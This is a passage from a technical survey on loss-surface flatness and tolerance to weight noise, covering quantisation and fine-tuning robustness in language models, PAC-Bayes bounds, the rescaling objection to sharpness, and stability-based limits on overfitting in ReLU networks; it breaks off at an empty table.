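At the 300% level, the noise reverses the sign of about 37% of the weights, so no quadratic approximation could apply. The experiment measures tolerance directly, without the Hessian. Neither rescaling nor larger weights in the final layer can explain the result. Because the noise is proportional to the weights, scaling up the final layer would scale up its noise equally and leave the decisions unchanged. But either the gradient penalty or the stability limit could have produced the extra tolerance, and the experiment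 measured accuracy on test images rather than the rise in training loss.

### Rounding the weights of language models

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and often faster. Language models usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight. Quantising to four bits leaves only 16 different values. Rounding each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s causes errors with a variance of about s²/12. If these errors were independent, the expected rise in loss would be about s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian.

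In practice, this is only a rough guide. Common methods use a separate scale for each group of about 128 weights, so rounding errors tend to grow with the size of the weights, much like proportional noise. Some methods also choose the rounding to change each layer's output as little as possible.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of training checkpoints from six openly documented model families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured the damage as the percentage rise in loss on held-out text.

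The clearest case is SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers kept the step size constant for most of the run, then reduced it to zero in a phase called decay. After an early rise, the damage from 4-bit quantisation stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens. It then rose sharply during the decay, while the loss of the unquantised model fell.

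In one such run, the effect of the decay is mixed with that of the extra data, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model and started the decay at different points, after roughly 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The damage rose during the decay each time and ended at similar levels, despite the tenfold difference in data.

They also varied the highest step size used in training. Quantisation did less damage to models trained with larger steps, even between step sizes of 0.001 and 0.003, which gave similar losses before quantisation. It also moved the weights of the larger-step models further, so those models must have been flatter in the direction of the rounding errors.

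The curvature measurements fit the noise formula. While the step size was constant, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose for a time, but the others stayed small and the trace was stable. During the decay, all the measured eigenvalues rose, and the trace jumped along with the quantisation damage. Direct measurements are useful here because these models were trained with variants of Adam, and with Adam the step size doesn't determine the ordinary sharpness.

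Gradients also grow near the end of training, which was another possible cause of the damage from quantisation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this with a modified optimiser that reduced the growth. The damage was almost identical, so gradient growth alone doesn't explain it.

Larger steps don't always produce a better final model, because decaying the step size lowers the loss before rounding. A flatter model ends up with a lower loss only if rounding raises the sharper model's loss by more than the initial gap between them. In one experiment, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the step size constant and averaged the weights of five successive checkpoints. At full precision, the averaged model had a higher loss than models trained with decay. After 3-bit quantisation, its loss was lower than that of every decayed model.

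Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar trade-off in models with 60 million parameters, trained on 192 billion tokens. The damage from 4-bit quantisation kept falling as they raised the peak step size to 0.003, ten times the best value for the unquantised model. Decaying the step size over the last 10% of training, rather than the last 20%, also reduced the damage, although 20% gave the best unquantised model. Larger steps and shorter decay also made the models more tolerant of Gaussian noise.

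Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against perturbed weights, had a similar effect. With 24 billion training tokens, 4-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.08 instead of 0.14. When Watts and colleagues used the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of training a billion-parameter model, quantisation reduced benchmark scores by 40% less than after ordinary training.

### Does longer pre-training make models more fragile?

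Developers pre-train a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning can damage what the model learnt earlier. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pre-training can make this damage worse.

A checkpoint of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, was better after 3 trillion tokens of pre-training than after 2.3 trillion. But after both checkpoints were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the one with more pre-training did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a science-question benchmark. This reversal did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens.

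Springer and colleagues then trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. The longer the pre-training, the more a fixed amount of Gaussian noise in the weights damaged predictions on general text. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size also did more damage after longer pre-training. With enough noise, the predictions of the perturbed model improved with more pre-training at first and then got worse, because the growing damage exceeded the gains from learning.

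They explain how this can happen in a model that multiplies two d × d weight matrices to copy a target matrix. Gradient flow from a small starting point learns the target's components one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s removes s² from the loss. It also adds s to the sum of squared weights in each matrix. Noise of variance σ² multiplies those weights and raises the expected loss by dσ² for each unit added to either sum, or 2dσ²s in total. The net change in the noisy loss is therefore

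2dσ²s − s² = (2dσ² − s)s

When the weights are noisy, learning a component helps only if its strength is more than 2dσ², which is 0.5 for d = 100 and σ = 0.05. Learning a weaker component makes the result worse, although it would help if there were no noise.

This calculation uses gradient flow, so more learning can make a model more fragile without any change in step size. In real pre-training, step-size decay may explain much of the effect. Springer and colleagues reduced the step size to zero along a cosine curve in every small run, so all of these runs ended at the same step size, but the longer ones took more steps at small step sizes. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used a cosine schedule, quantisation damage grew with the amount of data. When they held the step size constant and then decayed it, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and didn't grow in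 one with 160 million.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied how decaying the step size affects fine-tuning. They estimated sharpness by adding tiny Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring the change in the model's predictions. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, this estimate stayed level while the step size was constant and rose steeply during the decay. At the same point, SmolLM3 also began to lose more of its general ability when fine-tuned.

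A direct test did not reproduce the rise in sharpness. Rofin and colleagues continued training SmolLM3 from a checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once with a constant step size and once with the step size decaying over the second 1,000 steps. The estimated sharpness was similar in both runs and fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that the different training data affected it. The result weakens their case that decay causes the rise, but a short continuation on different data is weaker evidence than full training runs that differ only in their schedule.

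Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, carried out such runs with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the Hessian trace was two to three times as large with decay as with a constant step size. The constant step size gave a worse pre-training loss, by 0.071 in the smaller model and 0.127 in the larger one. After fine-tuning, though, the models trained without decay scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average than the best of those trained with it.

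This is good evidence that decay raises the trace, but weaker evidence that the trace determines how well fine-tuning works. Across the smaller model's schedules, the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.709, but the sample was small. The scores also depended on learning new behaviour as well as on tolerating changes to the weights.

Watts and colleagues tested the role of curvature more directly. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the quadratic estimate of the rise in pre-training loss is

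½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖² × (the curvature along Δ)

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction Δ that is neither random nor the worst possible, so the curvature along Δ is a better measure than the trace or the sharpness. In models with 60 million parameters fine-tuned on computer code, larger steps in pre-training lowered this curvature. Models pre-trained with larger steps also lost less of their earlier ability for the same success on the new task.

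The estimate usually exceeded the actual rise in loss, so it served as a rough upper limit. It was most accurate when fine-tuning used small steps, and less accurate for models with longer pre-training, which fine-tuning damaged most.

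## Does tolerance to weight noise imply good generalisation?

Tolerance to weight noise does not by itself imply good generalisation. Two arguments connect them, one from data compression and one from statistics, but both also depend on how far the trained weights lie from a guess made before training. A well-known objection is that a network can be made as sharp as one likes without changing any of its predictions. Several newer measures of flatness avoid this problem, but that isn't enough to guarantee good results on new data.

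### Fewer bits for weights that tolerate noise

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) treats learning as sending a message. A sender knows the training inputs and the right outputs, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then sends its weights and its errors so that the receiver can correct the network's outputs. A more complicated network makes smaller errors, but its weights take more bits to send. According to the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the shortest total message.

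Weights that tolerate noise are cheaper to send, because fewer of their digits matter. To calculate the saving, suppose that the sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution P for the weights, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, Q, centred on the trained weights, whose width is the amount of noise in them. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick precise weights from Q, and sends them in a code based on P. Once the receiver has the weights and the errors, it can repeat the training, reconstruct Q and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the cost. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

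KL(Q‖P) = the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q

For example, a weight might have a value of 1 and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sending it takes 3.3 bits if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 6.6 bits if the standard deviation is 0.01, and 10 bits if it is 0.001.

A simple count shows why a short description can limit overfitting. A classifier with a true error rate of e has a chance of at most exp(−en) of getting all n training examples right by luck. There are only 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits, so the chance that any classifier this bad has such a description and fits all the data is at most 2ᵏ exp(−en). Setting this to 5% and solving for e shows that, with 95% confidence, a classifier with a k-bit description that fits all the data has an error rate of at most

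(k ln 2 + 3)/n

With 60,000 examples and 10,000 bits, this is 11.6%. With 100,000 bits it is more than 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, because otherwise one could assign a very short code word to whatever network training produced. Even with a code fixed in advance, the right function may have a long description, and preferring short descriptions would then lead away from it. Takeishi (2026) restates the argument in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, with the caveat that simplicity is not guaranteed to help without further assumptions about the data and the architecture.

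Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, applied the idea to the shape of the loss. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings where the error stays roughly constant. Their method looks for a large box around the weights within which the network's outputs barely change, because a larger box means the weights can be described in fewer bits.

Besides a large box, they required each weight's range within the box to have the same effect on the outputs. Suppose the output is ten times as sensitive to one weight as to another. A box that extends 0.1 either way along both weights has the same area as one that extends 0.032 along the sensitive weight and 0.32 along the other, so both need the same number of bits. But the average squared change in the output is five times as large in the first box.

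They tested the method on a noisy classification task with 200 training points and networks of 20 hidden units. Over ten runs, ordinary training gave a test error 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, while their method came within 0.25 points of it. Their method also left only one hidden unit active, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a wider minimum from the effect of a much simpler network.

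### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a guarantee that involves the same KL divergence. Choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. After training on n examples, choose any distribution Q, which may depend on the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

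Both errors are averages over networks whose weights are drawn at random from Q. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) uses this form.

The last term, the complexity term, allows for the possibility that the weights fit the training data partly by chance. Weights drawn from P do not depend on the training data, so their training error is an unbiased estimate of their true error. Training shifts the distribution towards weights that do well on the training examples, some of them by chance. The further Q has moved from P, the more the training error could understate the true error. More data shrinks the complexity term. The quantity ln(n/δ) accounts for the confidence level at which the bound holds, and it is usually small.

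Now let P and Q be Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and let d be the distance between their centres. The KL divergence is then

KL(Q‖P) = d²/(2σ²)

Suppose the trained weights lie at a distance of 10 from a centre fixed before training, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence). Noise of σ = 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 100/0.02 = 5,000. Since ln(n/δ) is about 14, the complexity term is √(5,014/119,998), or about 0.20. Halving σ to 0.05 quadruples the KL divergence and doubles the complexity term to about 0.41.

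But less noise lowers the other part of the bound, the training error of the noisy network. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) split this error into the error of the original network and the rise caused by the noise. They call the rise expected sharpness. The bound also applies to any loss between 0 and 1. If the network has zero training loss and a Hessian trace of 20, the quadratic estimate is that noise raises the loss by about 10σ².

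| Noise σ | Rise in training loss | Complexity term | Bound on new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The best choice is close to σ = 0.1. With much smaller noise the bound exceeds 1, which makes it vacuous, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. (Choosing σ after training adds a little to the complexity term, because the bound must then hold for every candidate σ at once.)

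If we ignore the small logarithm and write T for the trace, the best value of the bound is about

1.5 × (Td²/4n)^(1/3)

Halving the trace lowers the bound by about 21%, and halving the distance from the prior's centre lowers it by about 37%. So a flat minimum far from the centre can have a worse guarantee than a sharper one nearby.

The guarantee also applies only to the network with noise in its weights, and the original network may do better or worse. Because the guarantee is only an upper bound, a large value doesn't mean that the network generalises badly.

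### Bounds for real networks

For a long time, all generalisation bounds for large networks were vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy calculated that one standard bound based on network size was already vacuous on MNIST for a network with 72 units in its first hidden layer. In 2017 they published what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples.

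They began with weights found by stochastic gradient descent on a two-class version of MNIST, then adjusted the centre of Q and a separate noise level for every weight to minimise the bound. Across several architectures, the bounds on test error were 16% to 22%, compared with around 3% for bounds calculated from held-out data. The method therefore proved that these networks had learnt something general, but it guaranteed much less accuracy than the held-out data did. The optimised distribution is centred somewhat away from the weights that ordinary training found.

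Later work has tightened PAC-Bayes bounds by compressing the network, a return to the idea of description length. *Position* (2025), which argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile, cites one such paper, whose title describes its bounds as tight enough to explain generalisation.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether both parts of the bound, expected sharpness and the size of the weights, are necessary. They trained image networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either the real labels or random ones. In some comparisons, the networks that had memorised random labels were less sharp than those that had learnt the real ones, so ranking them by sharpness alone gave the wrong order. Using both parts gave the right order, because networks trained on random labels had larger weights at the same expected sharpness. In another test, they mixed different numbers of randomly labelled images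 into the training data. Networks with a higher test error again had larger weights at the same expected sharpness.

The combined measure also failed in one case. On MNIST, test error kept falling as networks grew beyond 128 hidden units, but the measure didn't fall with it. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes this work as mainly qualitative, aimed at showing that a second factor is necessary rather than at measuring how much the two factors explain.

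The second factor also explains Harwani's pair of networks, which have the same Hessian trace although one has merely memorised its training examples. The memorising network has a high error on new examples, so any valid bound on that error must also be high. Therefore, either its weights lie far from any centre fixed in advance, or the network tolerates too little noise to make the complexity term small.

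### The same function at any sharpness

In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, the settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that any ReLU network can also have weight settings that give the same function but differ in sharpness.

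They used the rescaling symmetry of these networks. Multiplying all the weights leading into a hidden layer by a positive number α, and dividing all the weights leading out of it by α, leaves the network's training and test error unchanged.

Rescaling does change the Hessian. Entries for two weights in the first layer shrink by a factor of α², entries for two weights in the second layer grow by a factor of α², and mixed entries stay the same. In the two-weight model, all four entries are 1 at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.01 and 100, and the others are still 1. Unless the Hessian is zero, some choice of α makes the sharpness and the trace arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once in deeper networks, so counting sharp directions instead of looking only at the sharpest one doesn't help.

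Other definitions of flatness also fail. One uses the largest rise in loss within some distance ρ of the minimum. Rescaling the layers so that the first has norm less than ρ makes this rise large, because a perturbation of that size can set the whole layer to zero, and the output then no longer depends on the input. For example, at (0.05, 20), moving a by 0.05 gives f(x) = 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. Another definition uses the volume of the low-loss region around the minimum. This region extends without limit along the rescaled copies of the minimum, so its volume is infinite at every minimum with non-zero layers, and all of them count as equally flat.

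Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for one measure, which takes the largest rise in loss only within a random subspace of the weights. But this measure does have the problem under weight normalisation, a common technique that stores each weight vector as a length and a direction. The vector that stores the direction can have any scale, and a larger scale makes the loss flatter with respect to that vector.

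Curvature also depends on which parameters we use to describe the same model. For example, the loss ½(w − 1)² has a curvature of 1 at its minimum. If we write w = u³ and treat u as the parameter, the curvature at the minimum becomes 9. A statement about flatness therefore has to specify the parameters.

This argument refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly, because every network that generalises well has arbitrarily sharp copies. It also shows that sharpness, the trace or the volume can't be used on its own to rank arbitrary settings of the weights. It doesn't refute the observation that, among networks produced by ordinary training, the flatter ones often generalise better. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for a more careful definition of flatness.

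Rescaling also cannot make every bad function look flat. Let T₁ and T₂ be the two layers' contributions to the trace before rescaling. After rescaling, the trace is T₁/α² + α²T₂, which is never less than 2√(T₁T₂). In the two-weight model this lower bound is 2, the value at (1, 1). Rescaling therefore does not settle whether a sufficiently flat minimum must generalise well. The counterexample of Schliserman and colleagues bears on that question because it is a very flat minimum that does badly on new data.

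### Does the distance from the prior solve the problem?

The PAC-Bayes bound depends on distance as well as flatness, and its distance term, d²/(2σ²), cancels the effect of one kind of rescaling. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) leaves all its classifications unchanged. The doubled network tolerates twice as much noise, so it looks flatter, but it is also twice as far from zero. If P is centred at zero and the noise in both P and Q also doubles, d²/(2σ²) stays the same.

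Unequal rescaling still changes the bound, although the function without noise stays the same. With P centred at zero and noise of 0.1 in both weights, rescaling from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) makes both parts of the bound worse. The KL divergence rises from 100 to about 5,000, and the expected rise in loss goes from 0.01 to 0.5.

Adding equal noise to both networks produces different random functions. Rescaling the noise as well, to a standard deviation of 1 in the first weight and 0.01 in the second, removes this difference. The random function is then exactly the one that noise with standard deviation 0.1 produces around (1, 1), so its true error is the same. But with P unchanged, the KL divergence is about 5,050 instead of 100.

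Both values are still valid upper limits for the same random function, so one can use the lower one. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, therefore search over all rescalings of the hidden units for the one with the smallest KL divergence, using an algorithm that they proved finds the minimum. They tested this on MNIST networks with test accuracies of about 96% to 98% and on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 86%. The search typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which brought some previously vacuous bounds below 100%.

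That is progress on a flaw in the bound, but an error bound just below 100% explains very little about a network that is right 86% of the time. Rouchouse and colleagues also proved that comparing P and Q in a representation where all rescaled copies coincide would never give a worse bound and could give a better one. But in general, nobody has a formula for the KL divergence in that representation, even when P and Q are Gaussian.

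### Scaling the noise to each weight

Another solution is to measure flatness with perturbations proportional to the weights, which have the same effect on every rescaled copy of a ReLU network. If D is the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, the sharpness under such perturbations, called adaptive sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of DHD. In the two-weight model, every entry of DHD is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the adaptive sharpness is 2 at both points. In 2021, Kwon and three colleagues based a training method, adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, on this idea.

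Making the noise proportional to each weight's size answers the rescaling objection, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest giving weight wᵢ noise of standard deviation σᵢ = α|wᵢ| + β, where α and β are constants. The KL divergence is then the sum of wᵢ²/(2σᵢ²). If β is zero, every non-zero weight contributes 1/(2α²), so the complexity term depends on the number of non-zero weights but not on their values. For 10% noise in the CIFAR-10 network with 1,649,402 parameters that Zhang and colleagues trained, the KL divergence would be about 82 million. With 50,000 training images, the complexity term would be nearly 29, and any value above 1 makes the bound useless.

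With a positive β, small weights add little to the bound, but the result again depends on how the weights are rescaled. A second, technical problem is that the formula requires P to have the same noise levels as Q. These depend on the trained weights, but the theorem requires P to be chosen before seeing the data.

### Relative flatness and a second symmetry

In 2021, Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness, which combines the curvature of one layer with the size of that layer's weights. For the second weight, b, of the two-weight model, this means multiplying b² by the curvature along b, which is a². The product is 1 at every minimum.

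*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) summarises a theoretical link between this measure and generalisation. The theory splits the network into one part that extracts features from the input and another that turns them into a prediction. If the training examples represent the data well, and the right label changes little between inputs with similar features, then a prediction that is robust to small changes in the features should carry over to new inputs. The argument depends heavily on these assumptions, and a network that has learnt features in which different classes lie close together doesn't satisfy them, however flat its minimum.

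Taleghani and colleagues derived an exact formula for the curvature of a convolutional layer followed by averaging over the image and a standard classifier. The formula avoids estimating the Hessian trace with random vectors, but it covers only the final block of the network, so it can't detect sharpness in earlier layers.

Opazo found that a common shortcut for relative flatness fails under a different symmetry. Classifiers usually convert one score per class into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class therefore doesn't change the predictions, and it doesn't change exact relative flatness either. But the shortcut multiplies the total squared weight by a curvature term, so its value grows without limit as the added vector gets longer.

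A classifier with two classes and one constant input of 1 shows the effect. If 88% of the training labels belong to the second class, the best fit is any pair of weights that differ by about 2.

| Weights of the two classes | Adaptive sharpness | Shortcut | Exact relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (0, 2) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| (9, 11) | 21.2 | 42.4 | 0.42 |

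All three rows give the same probabilities, and ordinary sharpness is 0.21 in each. Adaptive sharpness solved the rescaling problem, but it varies by a factor of about 100 here, so a measure that is invariant to one symmetry may not be invariant to another.

The second row follows a standard convention that sets one class's weights to zero. Opazo proved that this doubles the shortcut on average, compared with weights that have a mean of zero across the classes. Subtracting the mean across classes from every class's weights before calculating the shortcut corrects this. The correction also matters in training. In 45 paired tests, Opazo started from two versions of the same classifier and took one training step on each, with the shortcut as a penalty. The two versions then made different predictions unless the penalty used the corrected shortcut.

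### Measuring curvature against changes in predictions

A more ambitious approach compares the curvature of the loss with the rate at which small movements of the weights change the network's predictions. The Fisher information matrix, G, measures that rate. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. At a minimum, a smooth, invertible change of parameters transforms G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same. In theory, this holds for every such change, including w = u³.

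However, the definition requires G to have an inverse, and rescaling symmetry prevents that. In the two-weight model that motivates the measure, moving along the curve ab = 1 changes no prediction, so G has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction and the measure is undefined.

With squared error, H equals G at any solution that fits every label exactly, if G is calculated from the same training inputs. If we ignore the directions in which predictions don't change, the trace of G⁻¹H is then the number of remaining directions. In the two-weight model this is 1 at every minimum, so the trace is invariant but doesn't help us tell good interpolating solutions from bad ones.

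In their experiments, which use cross-entropy, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonals of G and H and add a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant.

Their theory has other gaps. They conclude that a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees better generalisation at minima that are flat by their measure, but the bound they print has the sharpness in the denominator, so the bound on the generalisation gap is smaller for sharper minima. They also argue that SGD favours minima that are flat in this sense, but they note in the proof that the probability they calculate for each minimum depends only on H, and that G enters because they multiply and divide by the same quantity.

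Whether any of these invariant measures predicts test results is a separate, empirical question. Invariance only removes one reason why a measure might fail.

### Rescaling changes what training does

The last reply to Dinh and colleagues is that training can proceed differently from different weights that compute the same function. By their own formulas, rescaling divides the first layer's gradient by α and multiplies the second layer's by α, so the next step changes the network's function by a different amount. For the same small error, a gradient descent step near (10, 0.1) changes the product ab about 50 times as much as a step near (1, 1).

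At a step size of η = 0.1, the sharpness limit of 2/η is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). The sharpness of a trained network therefore depends partly on the step size used to train it, and the existence of very sharp copies doesn't make that sharpness meaningless.

This explains which weights training selects, but not why the function they compute should be better. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so ruling out the second setting can't improve any prediction. Neyshabur and colleagues set two requirements for a measure meant to explain generalisation. Low values must ensure that a network generalises, and training on real data must produce low values. The effect of rescaling on gradient descent concerns only the second requirement.

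Sensitivity to rescaling isn't obviously an advantage either. Neyshabur and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Path-SGD, an optimiser designed to be unaffected by rescaling the weights, generalised better than ordinary SGD.

A limit on sharpness can rule out a function only if it rules out every setting of the weights that computes that function. Suppose the single training example in the two-weight model has the label Φ instead of 1, so that the right function is f(x) = Φx. Every exact fit then has ab = Φ, and even the flattest has a sharpness of 2|Φ|. At η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only on slopes between −10 and 10. This limit helps if steep functions are the ones that fit noise in the data. But if the true slope is 20, every setting of the weights that computes the right function is too sharp for gradient descent to settle on.

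## When does a limit on sharpness provably prevent overfitting?

A limit on sharpness provably prevents overfitting in some two-layer networks trained with squared error, mainly when the data have few dimensions and only away from the edges of the data's range. With one input variable, gradient descent can't settle on a function that fits every noisy label unless its steps are tiny. With many input variables, the guarantee can become too weak to be useful, and with logistic loss, some of the flattest solutions memorise the training labels completely. These theorems describe the solutions where gradient descent can stay, but don't prove that training reaches them.

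### From curvature to bends

A limit on sharpness rules out a function if the lowest sharpness at which a network can represent that function is above the limit. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) gives a lower bound on this lowest sharpness for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and one output.

Such a network computes a line with bends. It adds up the contributions of its hidden units and a constant, the output bias. Each unit contributes b × ReLU(ax + c), which is zero on one side of the point t = −c/a and has slope ab on the other, so it changes the slope of the function by |ab| at t.

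With the loss L = (1/2n) Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ)

where ∇ means the derivative with respect to the weights. At an interpolating solution the second sum is zero, and H is the average outer product of the output's gradients. Its largest eigenvalue is then at least the squared length of the average gradient.

That length is easy to calculate. The output bias contributes 1, because raising it raises every output equally. Now take a hidden unit that is active to the right of t. Let p be the fraction of training inputs to the right of t, m their average distance from t and μ their average position. The unit's three parameters contribute

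p²(a²m² + b²(1 + μ²)) ≥ 2|ab| × p²m√(1 + μ²)

because the sum of two squares is at least twice their product. The left side changes if we double a and halve b, but the right side depends only on the change of slope |ab|, so the bound holds for every rescaled copy of the network.

Write g(t) for the factor p²m√(1 + μ²). A unit that is active to the left of t has a similar factor, calculated from the inputs on that side, and g is the smaller of the two. Adding up the units shows that the sharpness is at least 1 plus twice the weighted sum of all the slope changes. If the sharpness is at most 2/η, then

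∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

For a line with bends, the integral is the sum of the slope changes, each multiplied by g at the bend. Larger steps allow less total bending, however many hidden units the network has. The theorem also covers minibatch training. It assumes that no bend falls exactly on a training input, but Mulayoff and colleagues give a second version, with an extra term, for networks where some do.

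The weight g is small when the bend is near the edge of the data, where few inputs lie beyond the bend and those few are close to it. The table shows this for many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, with η = 0.5. The last column gives the largest slope change that the limit allows at each position if the function has no other bends.

| Position of the bend | Weight g | Largest slope change |
|---|---|---|
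| 0 | 0.140 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.0195 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 8,700 |

Beyond the last training input g is zero, so the step size doesn't restrict the function there at all.

Mulayoff and colleagues also trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum, where the network's function was smoother, especially where g was large.

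### Why noisy labels are hard to fit exactly

Suppose the true function is zero, so the labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ, and the n inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1. Neighbouring labels differ by roughly σ over a distance of about 2/n. A function that fits all the labels therefore has slopes of order σn, and its slope changes by a similar amount at almost every point. The total change in slope is of order σn².

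By the formula above, this total can't be much larger than 1/η. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with high probability, gradient descent can settle at an interpolating solution in this example only if η is at most of order 1/n² for a given noise level. With ten times as much data, the steps would have to be about a hundred times smaller, and adding hidden units doesn't relax this requirement.

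If gradient descent settles somewhere else, the second sum in the Hessian no longer vanishes. Qiao and colleagues showed that it loosens the limit only slightly. For inputs between −1 and 1,

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + √(2L)

where √(2L) is the root-mean-square training error. This holds wherever the sharpness is at most 2/η, even if the weights are not at a minimum.

A limit on bending makes noise harder to fit. Qiao and colleagues proved that in any interval where g stays above some constant, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. If the inputs are spread evenly, the middle two-thirds of their range is such an interval. The result requires the labels and the network's outputs to be bounded.

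A small generalisation gap doesn't mean a low error. A horizontal line has no bends, but it may fit the training data and new data equally badly. To prove that the error itself is low, Qiao and colleagues make further assumptions:

- The true function bends by no more than a limit that depends on the step size.
- Every weight in the network stays below some fixed size.
- Within the interval, the network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, which puts its training loss below the noise level.

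Under these assumptions, the mean squared difference between the learned and true functions at the training inputs in the interval falls as n^(−4/5), again up to logarithmic factors, so halving this error takes about 2.4 times as much data. No method has a faster worst-case rate for functions of this kind, and kernel methods, a standard alternative to neural networks, are provably slower.

The theorem assumes, but does not guarantee, that gradient descent reaches a training loss below the noise level. Qiao and colleagues found numerically that it did so over a wide range of step sizes. If the steps are too large, the assumption fails because the stable functions are too smooth to follow the true function. In their experiments, the error was lowest at an intermediate step size.

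### Many inputs

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the limit on interpolating solutions to d-dimensional inputs. Each hidden unit now switches on at a hyperplane instead of a point. Its slope change is the length of its incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight, and p is the fraction of training inputs on its active side. The weighted sum of slope changes is again at most 1/η − 1/2.

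Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied how well such networks generalise when they are not required to interpolate. They assumed that the inputs are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. In this setting, the generalisation gap of flat solutions still goes to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. But in the worst case the largest gap among these solutions shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), and Liang and colleagues proved only that it shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors.

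With 19 inputs, the lower bound is of order n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. The table gives the corresponding factors for both bounds.

| Inputs d | Extra data to halve the lower bound | Extra data to halve the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
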